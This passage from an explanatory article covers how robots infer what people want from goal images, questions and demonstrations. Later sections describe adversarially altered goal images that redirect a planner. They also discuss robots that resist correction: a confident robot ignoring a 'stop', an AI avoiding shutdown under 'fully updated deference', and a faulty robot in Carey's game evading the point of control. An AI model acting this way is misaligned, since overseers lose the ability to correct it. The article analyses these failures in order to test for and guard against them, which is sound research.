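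A kitchen robot could use this procedure to decide whether to ask about a vase between the mug and the shelf. It wouldn't ask about the newspaper, because no route to the shelf requires removing it. The procedure assumes that the robot knows its task, but a robot with a goal image also has to consider whether removing the newspaper is part of the task.

### Choosing the question

Suppose the robot may ask one question, covering $k$ features, and will learn for each of them whether it is free. Let $Q$ be the features it asks about and $C$ the features that really are free. The robot may then change only features that are in both sets, and $u(Q, C)$ is the value of the best plan that respects this. Zhang and colleagues choose the question with the smallest maximum regret:

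$$\min_Q \max_{Q',\, C} \left[u(Q', C) - u(Q, C)\right]$$

where $Q'$ is any other question about $k$ features. The regret is how much the robot could lose by having asked the wrong thing.

For example, suppose the travel times are 5 minutes for the route over the carpet, 8 for moving the first box, 9 for moving the second, 11 for walking round the boxes, and 20 for a long detour that changes nothing.

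| Question about | Worst case for this question | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | The carpet is locked and the second door is free | 9 minutes |
| Second door | The door is locked and the carpet is free | 15 minutes |
| Carpet and first box | The carpet is locked, and the box and door are free | 12 minutes |
| Carpet and second door | The carpet is locked, and the first box and door are free | 3 minutes |

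If the robot can ask about only one feature, it should ask about the carpet. If it can ask about two, it should also ask about the door, because permission to move a box is useless without permission to open the door behind it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid, varying the positions of 10 carpets that a robot might or might not be allowed to walk on. It always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search. That search slowed down quickly as the number of features per question grew. A simpler method, which builds the question one plan at a time by adding all the unknown features that the plan would change, did nearly as well for short questions. The algorithm's lead over this method was largest when the robot could ask about 4 of 10 relevant carpets. With fewer relevant carpets, there was less to choose between, and when a question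 could cover nearly all of them, almost any choice was good.

They also tried doors that the person would allow the robot to open as long as it closed them afterwards. With the simpler method, the robot asked whether the second door was locked and whether it had to close the door. With the regret-based method, it asked about the door and the carpet but not about closing the door, because closing it takes only one extra step. Similarly, a robot in the kitchen that moves a vase to reach past it would put the vase back without asking whether it needed to.

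### Finding a safe plan, or proving that there is none

In the 2018 method, the robot starts with a safe plan and asks questions to find a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot starts without a safe plan. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a plan that changes only what it has permission to change or learns that every plan would change something locked. In the second case, it tells the person that it can't do the task safely.

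The robot starts with a probability that each feature is free and tries to finish with as few questions as possible. Suppose there are two routes. Both change feature 1, and then one changes feature 2 and the other changes feature 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5 and the other two with probability 0.6. It may seem natural to begin with a feature that is likely to be free, but a robot that does so asks 2.24 questions on average. One that begins with feature 1 asks

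$$1 + 0.5\,(1 + 0.4) = 1.7$$

because a "no" about feature 1 rules out both routes at once.

If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, the robot should ask about feature 2 or 3 first instead. A safe route is unlikely to exist in this case, and the robot needs 2.09 questions on average to find out whether one does, compared with 2.71 if it starts with feature 1.

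Finding the best order of questions exactly takes too long when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues designed two approximate rules. Each favours questions that help find a safe plan or show that none exists. In grids with 10 to 14 carpets and 200 trials per setting, both came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds of computing per question, far longer than the approximate rules. The approximate rules also worked in a larger grid with 40 carpets.

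### What an answer is worth

Neither method puts a price on interrupting someone. To decide whether a question is worth asking at all, the robot can compare how well it expects to do with the answer and without it:

$$\sum_w P(w) \max_\xi V_w(\xi) \;-\; \max_\xi \sum_w P(w)\, V_w(\xi)$$

The first term lets the robot choose its plan after learning the wish $w$, and the second makes it choose before.

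With the stakes from the previous section, moving the mug without asking is worth 0.70. If the robot asks first, it moves the mug for the 80% of people who want that and leaves it for the other 20%, which is worth $0.80 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 0 = 0.80$, so the answer is worth 0.10. Without an answer about the newspaper, the robot leaves it, which is worth 0. With an answer, it can remove the newspaper for the 12% who want it gone, so the answer is worth 0.12. In each case, asking is worthwhile only if the interruption does less harm than the answer is worth.

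The answer about the newspaper is worth only slightly more than the one about the mug, although a mistake with the newspaper is ten times as bad. Without an answer, the robot would leave the newspaper where it is, so asking can only help by keeping it from missing a chance to clear the newspaper away. A question about the lamp is worth about 0.01, so the robot should never ask it.

One interruption can cover several questions. If disturbing the person carries a penalty of 0.15, asking about the mug or the newspaper alone isn't worthwhile, but asking about both at once is, because it has a value of 0.22.

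Without an answer about the mug, a robot that treats unknown features as locked would leave the mug where it is. The answer is therefore worth 0.80, and the robot should ask even if interrupting the person reduces the value by 0.50. A robot that maximises expected value would put the mug away without asking. Asking lets the first robot act, but its caution means more interruptions for the person.

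### Asking with pictures

The robot could ask its question with pictures instead of words. It could make two versions of the goal image, one with the newspaper on the counter and one without, and ask which the person prefers.

Mindermann and colleagues developed a similar kind of question for written rewards, in a method they call active inverse reward design. The program offers Alice a few rewards and asks which would lead to the best behaviour, instead of letting her write any reward she likes. In the flight example, it shows her two rewards that ignore stops, one of which picks a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice would rather have the $7 non-stop flight than either, but choosing the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Similarly, if the kitchen shelf is full, it could help for the robot to ask whether the person would rather have the mug in the sink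 or on the counter.

The program chooses the set of options $\mathcal{R}$ whose answer $c$ should tell it most about the true reward $r$, given the answers so far, $\mathcal{D}$:

$$H(c \mid \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{D}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[H(c \mid \mathcal{R}, r)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. The first term is large if the program can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew exactly what Alice wants. For example, suppose two pictures differ only in that the vase is 10 cm further to the left in one of them. If Alice doesn't care about the difference, she will choose at random, so the two terms cancel and the question is useless.

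In the experiments, the program learned more at first from one large set of options. After about five questions, small sets had given better results, even when the program picked them at random, and choosing them by the formula improved the results considerably. A simulated person gave all the answers, and Mindermann and colleagues assumed that people answer long lists as carefully as short ones, an assumption they call unrealistic.

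Another drawback of forcing a choice between two pictures is that people who don't mind either way still have to pick one. Among people who supply the casual photograph, about 12% want the newspaper gone, 59% don't mind and 29% would object. If those who don't mind choose at random, picking the bare counter raises the probability that the person wants the newspaper gone from 12% to only a little under 30%. It does rule out an objection, at least if the person looked properly. Adding an "either is fine" button would separate people who want the newspaper gone from those who don't mind. If an image editor makes the pictures, the robot also has to check that they differ only in the newspaper, because the person may otherwise be responding to another difference, such as a changed lamp.

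### Several pictures of success

Evidence is often easier to get without asking a question. For example, someone who already has several photographs of a kitchen they like can supply them all. In *DisCo RL* (2021), Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues proposed giving an agent a distribution over goals rather than a single goal, which can't express every task people might want done.

A simple version would measure where each object is in every photograph and calculate its average position $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$. The goal cost would then be

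$$\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the position of object $i$ in the predicted scene. If the mug's position varies by 1 cm and the vase's by 10 cm, being 10 cm off adds 100 for the mug and only 1 for the vase. The planner will then care much more about the mug. It still has a slight reason to move the vase to its average position, as it would with a filter that gives the vase a low weight.

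Averages can't express a goal such as "the fork is to the right of the plate", which many arrangements satisfy. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), Xie, Singh and colleagues taught a network to recognise such goals from five pictures of success. They first trained it on 122 other arrangement tasks, each with roughly 25 pictures of success and 45 of failure. This training chose the network's starting parameters so that a small adjustment, based on a few successes alone, would let it judge new pictures correctly. Once adjusted on five pictures of success at a new task, the network estimates the probability that any later picture shows success. *Visual Foresight* (2018) uses such a classifier to score predicted images, so the planner can aim for any scene that qualifies.

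The earlier tasks act as a prior over what people might want. Xie and colleagues put the robot arm in a random position in every picture, so the network learned that the arm's position doesn't matter. Given five kitchen photographs with the arm on the left, it wouldn't infer that the person wants the arm there. But the researchers decided what could matter when they labelled the earlier tasks. If newspapers never mattered in those tasks, five pictures of a bare counter may not be enough for the network to infer that the person wants newspapers cleared away.

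The classifier outperformed planners that tried to match the nearest of the five pictures. In a simulated 3D environment, an agent had to find a particular object among others. Over 45 trials, it succeeded 77.8% of the time with the classifier, 33% when it compared pixels and 44% when it compared embeddings. In a rope-arranging task, the classifier roughly halved the typical error, from 0.54 with pixels to 0.27, though a method that knew the rope's exact position reached 0.16. On a real robot arm, the most common failures involved unfamiliar extra objects. When the rope ended up in the wrong shape, the agent had usually found a shape that the classifier wrongly accepted.

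Pictures of success have an ambiguity that Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) explain in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*. If $p_U(s)$ is how often the person produces state $s$, successful or not, then

$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid \text{success})}{p_U(s)}\; p_U(\text{success})$$

The denominator plays the same role as the accident rate. The robot can't determine it from the examples, so it has to assume something about it. Earlier methods rely on the assumption, often unstated, that the person produces each state as often as it appears in the robot's own recordings.

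This can go wrong if a person usually puts things on a shelf at eye level but the robot has mostly practised with the bottom one. Suppose either shelf is fine, but the person uses the upper one 80% of the time, so 80% of their pictures show it. If only 20% of the robot's recordings show the upper shelf, the robot will conclude that the upper shelf is 16 times as likely to count as success as the bottom one. Eysenbach and colleagues found that their method often worked even when the assumption was false, and they also derived a version designed for the worst possible frequencies. With a single example, their problem reduces to reaching that one state, as in the literal reading.

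### Words and past behaviour

A few words given with the photograph can partly replace extra pictures. *Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) describes GRIF, a method that trains two networks to give similar embeddings to an instruction and its matching pair of images, one from before the task and one from after. The method uses pairs because instructions usually describe a change. The embeddings can then leave out most of what the two images have in common.

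At first, the networks often matched an instruction to the right room without identifying the task. He and Myers corrected this by taking up to half of the wrong answers in training from the same scene as the right one, so that recognising the room was no longer enough. About 7,000 of their recordings had instructions and 47,000 did not. The robot used all of them to learn to reach goal images, and matching the embeddings let it apply those skills to instructions. In real-world tests on 15 tasks in three scenes, it handled new instructions better than the alternatives. A policy trained only on the recordings with instructions completed none of the tasks.

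GRIF uses goal images mainly to train a robot that people then instruct in words. But a kitchen robot could use the same kind of matching to judge which difference between the counter and the photograph fits "put the mug away". It should then treat the words as evidence of what the person wants, not as a complete list. Suppose someone who wants only the mug moved would say just this 90% of the time, while someone who also wants the newspaper gone would say it 20% of the time. Hearing it lowers the probability that the person wants the newspaper gone from 12% to about 3%. According to He and Myers, their method isn't suited to instructions about how to do something, such as pouring slowly, since a pair of images doesn't show how the task was done.

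A person's past actions can also help. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated test with 290 preferences, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge or wiping surfaces before putting things on them. A model sees three demonstrations and then receives a vague instruction in a new scene. The main experiments covered preferences about where things go and the order of tasks. The table shows how often two models named the right preference.

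| Model and input | With demonstrations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, exact logs of the actions | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, video | 58% | 23% |

The average combines very different results for the two kinds of preference. Without demonstrations, GPT-5.5 named 82% of the preferences about placement but only 19% of those about order. Demonstrations raised these to 92% and 78%. General knowledge about where food belongs is therefore enough to infer most placement preferences. In the kitchen, a good prior would likewise predict where most food goes, but not whether this person keeps eggs in the fridge or the pantry.

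The models made roughly half as many planning errors when they stated the preference before planning. Stating the preference also gives the person something to correct, since "you like the counter clear" is easier to check than a plan. But Xu and colleagues selected relevant demonstrations for the models, whereas a household robot would have to find them among months of recordings.

### Deciding when to interrupt

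Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combined actions, words and questions in one system, called BALI. It helps someone cook without knowing the recipe. The person might ask for "a sweet, healthy breakfast" and fetch some oats. A language model suggests dishes that fit both, and the robot plans a few steps ahead towards the likely ones. It interrupts when

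$$H(g) > C(t)\,\log n$$

where $H(g)$ is the entropy of its beliefs about the dish, $n$ is the number of dishes it is considering, and $C(t)$ is the cost of interrupting. This cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. To choose a question, the robot works out how much each one would reduce the entropy on average. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the person could be making either porridge or a parfait.

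In 967 simulated trials with recipes averaging about 23 steps, systems that relied on language alone or actions alone made between 11 and 14 mistakes per trial. BALI made 4.90 without asking questions. When it could ask, it averaged about 1.9 questions per trial and made 4.10 mistakes with a small language model and 3.12 with a larger one. Its best guess about the dish was right 57.5% of the time without questions, and 75.2% or 78.9% with them. Most of the reduction in mistakes therefore came from combining what the person said and did, but the questions helped BALI identify the dish.

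The rule for interrupting depends on how uncertain the robot is, but not on how serious a mistake would be. Applied to single changes in the kitchen, it would compare $C(t)$ with an entropy of 0.72 for the mug and 0.52 for the newspaper. If $C(t)$ were 0.6, the robot would ask about the mug but not the newspaper, although the answer about the newspaper is worth slightly more. In cooking, ignoring the stakes probably does little harm, because most mistakes add an extra step or two.

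The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also tried the system with a real robot, but only in three trials with members of their own research group. The system needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step.

### When answers don't help

People get tired of answering questions and may start saying "yes" without looking. The next table shows how much an answer is worth when the person sometimes answers wrongly, regardless of what they want, and the robot takes these errors into account.

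| Wrong answers | Value for the mug | Value for the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0 |

If more than about 2.6% of answers are wrong, even a "yes" doesn't justify throwing the newspaper away, so there is no point in asking. A robot that acted on every "yes" anyway would do worse than one that never asked. With 5% wrong answers, its average result for the newspaper would be about −0.11.

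Making a mistake easier to undo can make asking worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. If the robot puts the newspaper in a drawer and the loss from a mistake is 0.5 instead of 5, asking is worthwhile until about 21% of the answers are wrong. Showing the person the crossword when asking also helps, because they don't have to remember what is on the counter.

If the person is out, what the robot can do again depends on its decision rule. A robot that maximises expected value can put away the mug, leave the newspaper and ask about it later. A robot that treats unknown features as locked can do only what it already has permission to do, which may be nothing useful in the situation that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2020. Waiting for a reply can also cause damage, as with the open fridge.

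Sometimes the person doesn't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues assume that people understand the features the robot asks about, and in their example the user knows what is in the boxes. But someone may not know whether a vase looks better 10 cm to the left until they have lived with it there, or whether their flatmate has finished the crossword. Xu and colleagues point to psychological research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences as they choose. If so, an answer may depend on which pictures the robot showed. If a change is easy to reverse, the robot could make it and ask a few days later.

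An answer also covers only what the person was thinking about when they gave it. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their questions can't reveal how Alice feels about a feature missing from the training environment. If someone tells the robot it may clear away newspapers when the only one on the counter is a week old, they haven't said whether it may clear away tomorrow's paper.

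## How the inference can be confidently wrong

A robot asks or holds back only if it is unsure. Once it is nearly certain that the person wants the newspaper gone, even a cautious robot will throw it away, because it gives almost no weight to the possibility that somebody is still reading it. Better decision rules can't prevent this, because the mistake is in the probabilities they use.

### Wishes the robot can't represent

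Under Bayes' rule, a wish with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero, whatever the evidence. The robot must divide all the probability among the other wishes, and it can assign nearly all of it to one that fits the photograph poorly, just because the rest fit even worse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design has this weakness. They don't expect it to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. In Lavaland, for example, a robot that described terrain by its red, green and blue values would probably have no such approximation in its prior.

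A short calculation shows why. Their maps show the target in yellow, grass in green and lava in red. On a screen, pure yellow is full red plus full green, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the colour values, then

$$r(\text{target}) = r(\text{lava}) + r(\text{grass})$$

If the robot learns in training that the target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, it will conclude that lava is worth 1.2, more than the target. When lava had a feature of its own, the robot stayed unsure about lava's value, but here it is as sure about lava as about the target and grass. Worst-case planning doesn't help, because every set of weights that fits the training gives lava the same high value. No set of weights can match what Alice wants, since making lava worth −10 and grass −0.2 would make the target worth −10.2.

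An embedding can cause the same problem in the kitchen. Suppose the person wants the vase kept intact and doesn't care about the lamp, but the encoder outputs a single number that goes up by 1 if the vase is standing and by 1 if the lamp is on.

| | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| Vase standing | 1 | 2 |
| Vase smashed | 0 | 1 |

A reward that ignores the light has to give 1 and 2 the same score, because a standing vase produces 1 with the lamp off and 2 with it on. But a smashed vase under a lit lamp also produces 1, so it gets the same score as an intact vase. This means no reward based on this number can favor keeping the vase intact while ignoring the light. A robot that has only seen the vase standing under a lit lamp may become sure that the person likes high numbers. If it later switches the lamp on and knocks the vase over, the number stays at 1 and the robot registers no loss.

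Real embeddings contain many numbers, which can solve the problem. If a second number went up by 1 for the vase and down by 1 for the lamp, the robot could add the two numbers to get a sum that depends only on the vase. This works with fixed weights only if the encoder mixes the vase and the lamp in the same way in every scene.

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that LeWorldModel doesn't treat objects this consistently. They took 4,000 scenes from PushT and moved the block or the agent, one at a time. Capturing 90% of the effect of moving the block took 52 of the roughly 101 directions in which the embeddings vary, and those 52 also captured 60% of the effect of moving the agent. The direction associated with the block also changed as the block moved, so weights that track the block in one place would work poorly in another. They didn't vary the lighting,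 so a vase and a lamp could be easier or harder to separate than the block and the agent.

A more flexible reward could use information that is still in the embedding, since Bhosikar and colleagues found that a nonlinear readout could still recover the block's position. A designer could also give the robot a list of objects and their positions instead of an embedding. Both are improvements, but somebody still has to make sure that the reward or the list includes everything the person might care about.

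In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from orders and then does what it estimates the person would like best, even if that differs from the order. A robot whose model lacked features the person cared about obeyed less often than it should have, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often.

In a kitchen version, a missing feature leads the robot to disobey. Suppose its only feature is the number of things put away, and the person tells it to put away the mug but leave the newspaper. The robot will put away both if it thinks the person likes things put away, and neither if it thinks they dislike it. No weight on this feature makes the person's order the best option, so the robot never follows it.

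This is a reason to give the robot more features than it seems to need. Milli and colleagues found that a robot with extra features still did better than one that simply obeyed. Extra features can make a robot hesitate if it treats every detail as a separate risk, but hesitation is easier to notice than a confident mistake.

### The same photographs from opposite wishes

Even with the true wish on its list, a robot needs a model of how people's wishes affect what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't supply one. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward and $p$ is the planner, meaning the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. The robot sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$, and many pairs produce the same behaviour:

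- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
- The person hates everything they do and always picks the option they like least.

For any sensible explanation $(p, R)$, there is also an opposite one, $(-p, -R)$, in which the person wants the reverse and reliably fails to get it. Both predict the same behaviour in every situation, so the robot can't choose between them however long it watches the person.

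The table shows two accounts of people who photograph their kitchens. The left column uses the original figures for the mug, and the right column assumes that people tend to photograph the opposite of what they want.

| | Photographs show what people want | Photographs show the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| People who want the mug on the shelf | 30% | 70% |
| Chance it is on the shelf in the photograph if they want it there | 95% | 10% |
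| Chance it is on the shelf in the photograph if they don't | 10% | 95% |
| Photographs that show it on the shelf | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Chance that someone who supplies such a photograph wants it there | 80% | 20% |

A robot that has seen a million photographs but never found out what anyone wanted has no evidence for either column over the other.

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out the second account, even though that account seems absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program can produce the opposite explanation by adding two minus signs to the sensible one, so the two are about equally simple. The three odd explanations in the list are also very short, because a program can build them directly from a description of the behaviour. A sensible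 explanation has to include details such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the odd ones, but they call this a conjecture. The conjecture is the weaker part of their case, because even a complicated explanation could be the shortest one available. Their argument about opposite wishes doesn't depend on it.

The best reply is that a robot can start with some assumptions about people. People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest. For the mug, the robot need only assume that people are more likely to supply a picture of a change if they want it than if they don't. This rules out the right-hand column and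 makes the photograph evidence that the person wants the mug moved. The assumption seems safe for ordinary household jobs, though it would be less safe for wishes that people conceal or don't understand themselves.

### A wrong accident rate

This assumption tells the robot which way the photograph should move its beliefs, but not how far. That depends on the accident rate, which for the newspaper was 0.80. Suppose the robot has watched a household where a newspaper was missing from the counter in only 1 of 50 views, and it uses this rate of 0.02 for a photograph from a home where the newspaper is usually missing. Its posterior becomes

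$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.02} \approx 0.84$$

instead of about 0.12. The table shows the effect on the decision, for different losses from removing the newspaper by mistake. Removing it is still worth 1 if the person wants it gone.

| Loss from a mistake | Value the robot expects from removing it | Real average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.82 | +0.03 |
| 0.5 | +0.76 | −0.33 |
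| 5 | +0.04 | −4.30 |
| 10 | −0.75 | −8.72 |

The wrong rate reverses the decision for any loss between about 0.13 and 5.3. This includes the original loss of 5, though only just.

More photographs make this worse. The next table assumes that every photograph shows a bare counter and that accidents in different photographs are independent. The last column is for a robot that assigns 90% probability to a rate of 0.02 and 10% to a rate of 0.80.

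| Photographs | True rate, 0.80 | Certain of 0.02 | 90% sure of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 84% | 52% |
| 2 | 14% | 99.6% | 61% |
| 3 | 16% | 99.99% | 65% |

Suppose a worst-case planner draws 20 sample wishes from the mistaken posterior after three photographs. All 20 would almost always include removing the newspaper, so the planner would remove it. Giving the higher rate some probability makes a big difference, because a rate of 0.80 explains three bare counters far better than a rate of 0.02 does. At 65%, a robot that expects to lose 5 from a mistake leaves the newspaper alone.

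Milli and colleagues found that some of a robot's errors about people do no harm. A robot that planned with the preferences that best fitted a person's orders took the same actions even if it was wrong about how often the person made mistakes. The decision about the mug also stays the same over a wide range of accident rates.

Mistakes that always go in the same direction are more dangerous than random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite two 2015 papers by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that a method that treats errors as random can go wrong when a person keeps repeating the same one. For example, someone who clears the counter before every photograph because they think people are supposed to will supply many pictures of bare counters, even if they don't want today's newspaper gone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer makes similar assumptions,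 and they planned to study systematic errors later.

### When the picture has been altered

The robot also has to read the goal image correctly. Bhosikar and colleagues altered goal images too slightly for people to notice, and LeWorldModel's planner then pursued a different goal. Its success rate on PushT, measured over 300 episodes, fell from 87% to 32%, although the model and planner were unchanged. Similar alterations also reduced success on the other three standard LeWorldModel tasks, and the size of the drop depended on how much each task relied on the object involved.

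LeWorldModel measures surprise by comparing its predictions with what the camera then shows. This measure didn't detect altered goal images, because the model never predicts the goal.

Treating the picture as evidence does not automatically make a robot safer. Suppose an altered picture makes the robot register that a glass has moved to the bin. Glasses rarely end up there by accident, so the robot might use an accident rate of 0.01. Even if the prior probability that the person wants the glass in the bin is only 5%, the posterior would be 83%. The calculation allows for changes the person didn't mean to ask for, but not for the robot registering changes that aren't in the picture. Someone who wanted to mislead the robot would do best to fake a change that rarely happens by chance.

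People may have little reason to tamper with a photograph of a kitchen, and ordinary camera noise is unlikely to cause this failure, since random noise twice the size of the attacker's changes had almost no effect on the planner. The attacker in these experiments also had full access to the encoder. But companies often share encoders publicly, and people take pictures from websites, so the risk is greater for a picture that other people have handled than for one the robot took itself.

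One simple defence is for the robot to describe in words what it is about to do. Someone who reads "put the glass in the bin" will notice that their photograph doesn't show that. This also catches ordinary encoder errors, but it works only if the person is present and the robot accepts their correction.

### When a robot stops accepting correction

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed when a robot has a reason to listen. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give the person a chance to stop it. Let $U$ be the value of the plan to the person, which the robot doesn't know for certain. If the person always makes the right choice, the advantage of letting them decide over the better of the other two options is

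$$\Delta = \min\left\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\right\}$$

For the mug, this is the smaller of 0.80 and 0.10, so waiting for the person is worth 0.10, the same as an answer to a question. The advantage of waiting is never negative, but it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is certain expects to do better by not letting them interfere. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version where the person first communicates a preference. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

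The newspaper example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the robot uses an incorrect accident rate of 0.02, the loss from a mistake is 5, and the person makes the wrong choice 1% of the time. The table shows what the robot expects from each option.

| Photographs of a bare counter | Removes it at once | Lets the person stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.990 |

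After three photographs, the robot prefers to ignore the person because it assigns a higher probability to a "stop" being a slip than a correction. The actual chance that the person wants the newspaper gone is only 16%, and removing it loses about 4.1 on average.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, argues more generally that a robot's uncertainty about what people want may not be a lasting reason to let them switch it off, even if it believes that they know better. The robot may do better to stay on, learn everything it can from them and then act on what it has learned. After that, people have nothing left to teach it. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence could resolve, the robot averages over it, as in planning with the average reward. A robot that can foresee all this has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

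Making people's wishes impossible to learn doesn't help. The robot had a reason to defer only because people's actions reflect what they want, and that is also why it can learn from them.

The robot can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI determined to fill the universe with paperclips and unsure only about people's favourite colour for them. Similarly, a kitchen robot might be sure that the person wants the newspaper gone and ask only whether to recycle it or put it in the general waste. Either answer would lead it to throw away the person's half-finished crossword.

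The danger arises when a robot defers only while it is unsure and its prior or model of people is mistaken. Arbital accepts that a robot that has learned the right wishes doesn't need correction, and says the problem would largely disappear if we knew how to write a prior that reliably led to those wishes.

A robot also has reasons to keep listening after it has learned a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot could know someone's preferences perfectly and still lack a fact that the person knows, such as that the crossword belongs to a flatmate. Wishes can also change. If there is only a 10% chance that a wish about last week's paper applies to today's, a probability of 99.99% falls back to 19%. But both reasons depend on the robot's model allowing for missing facts and changing wishes. *Human Control* (2023) makes the same dependence explicit by proving that one kind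 of preference-learning agent will accept being switched off if several conditions hold, including that the person asks for this only when it is needed and that the agent knows what the person can observe.

Another solution is to build in a stop command that the robot always obeys, whatever it believes. Carey (2017) tested this in a simple game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which it is and can advise the robot. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward contains a sign error, which makes the −50 look like +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says, and in 5% of games this loses 50. Averaged over all games, these losses come to 2.5 per game. No game earns more than 2, so the person loses on average however they play.

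A stop command changes nothing if the robot treats it only as advice. If the robot has to obey the command, the person can ask for the safe action and stop the robot if it does something else, which earns 0.9 on average. However, when Carey gave the faulty robot a way to avoid the point at which the person could stop it, the robot used it.

A built-in stop command also has a drawback, because people sometimes stop a robot by mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model does at least as well by following its own estimate as by always obeying, and better if the person isn't perfectly rational. In a kitchen, though, an unnecessary stop usually just leaves a mug on the counter for a while, which seems worth accepting for protection against a robot that is confidently wrong.

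### Testing for overconfidence

The most direct test is to collect goal images from real people, have the robot estimate what each person wants, and then ask them. If the robot is well calibrated, people will want about 84 of every 100 changes to which it assigns a probability of 84%. If it uses the wrong accident rate for the newspaper, they will want only about 12. Even 10 households would usually reveal an error this large. If the 84% were right, the chance that three or fewer of the 10 people wanted the newspaper gone would be about 1 in 50,000. At the true figure of about 12%, that chance is 98%.

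It takes far more data to confirm a probability of 99.99%, because a robot that confident should be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. A designer without tens of thousands of answers could reasonably cap the robot's confidence below that level. Some of the test households also have to differ from those the robot learned from. Otherwise, the test will miss the same situations the robot's training missed, just as Alice's tests did when none of her maps contained lava.

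Milli and colleagues suggest checking for missing features by looking at how the robot responds to a person's first order. Almost any first order is the best option under some set of preferences, so a robot that acts on the preferences best fitting the order should nearly always follow it. If the robot wouldn't follow the order, its features probably leave something out, and it should do as it is told. The robot that counts only how many things it has put away would fail this test if the first order were to leave the newspaper.

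Designers can check for mixed-up features by changing one thing at a time, as Bhosikar and colleagues did with the block. For example, they could photograph the same vase with the lamp on and off and see whether the robot's estimate about the vase changes. They could also give the robot altered pictures and check whether its description of the task still matches what a person sees.

The last test is to tell the robot to stop after it has seen a long run of evidence that all points the same way. A robot that stops after one photograph may not stop after three, so a test done when the robot is first put to use could miss the problem. Carey warns that a system that guards against only some kinds of error can still resist correction when it has one of the others, and this warning applies to all these tests.
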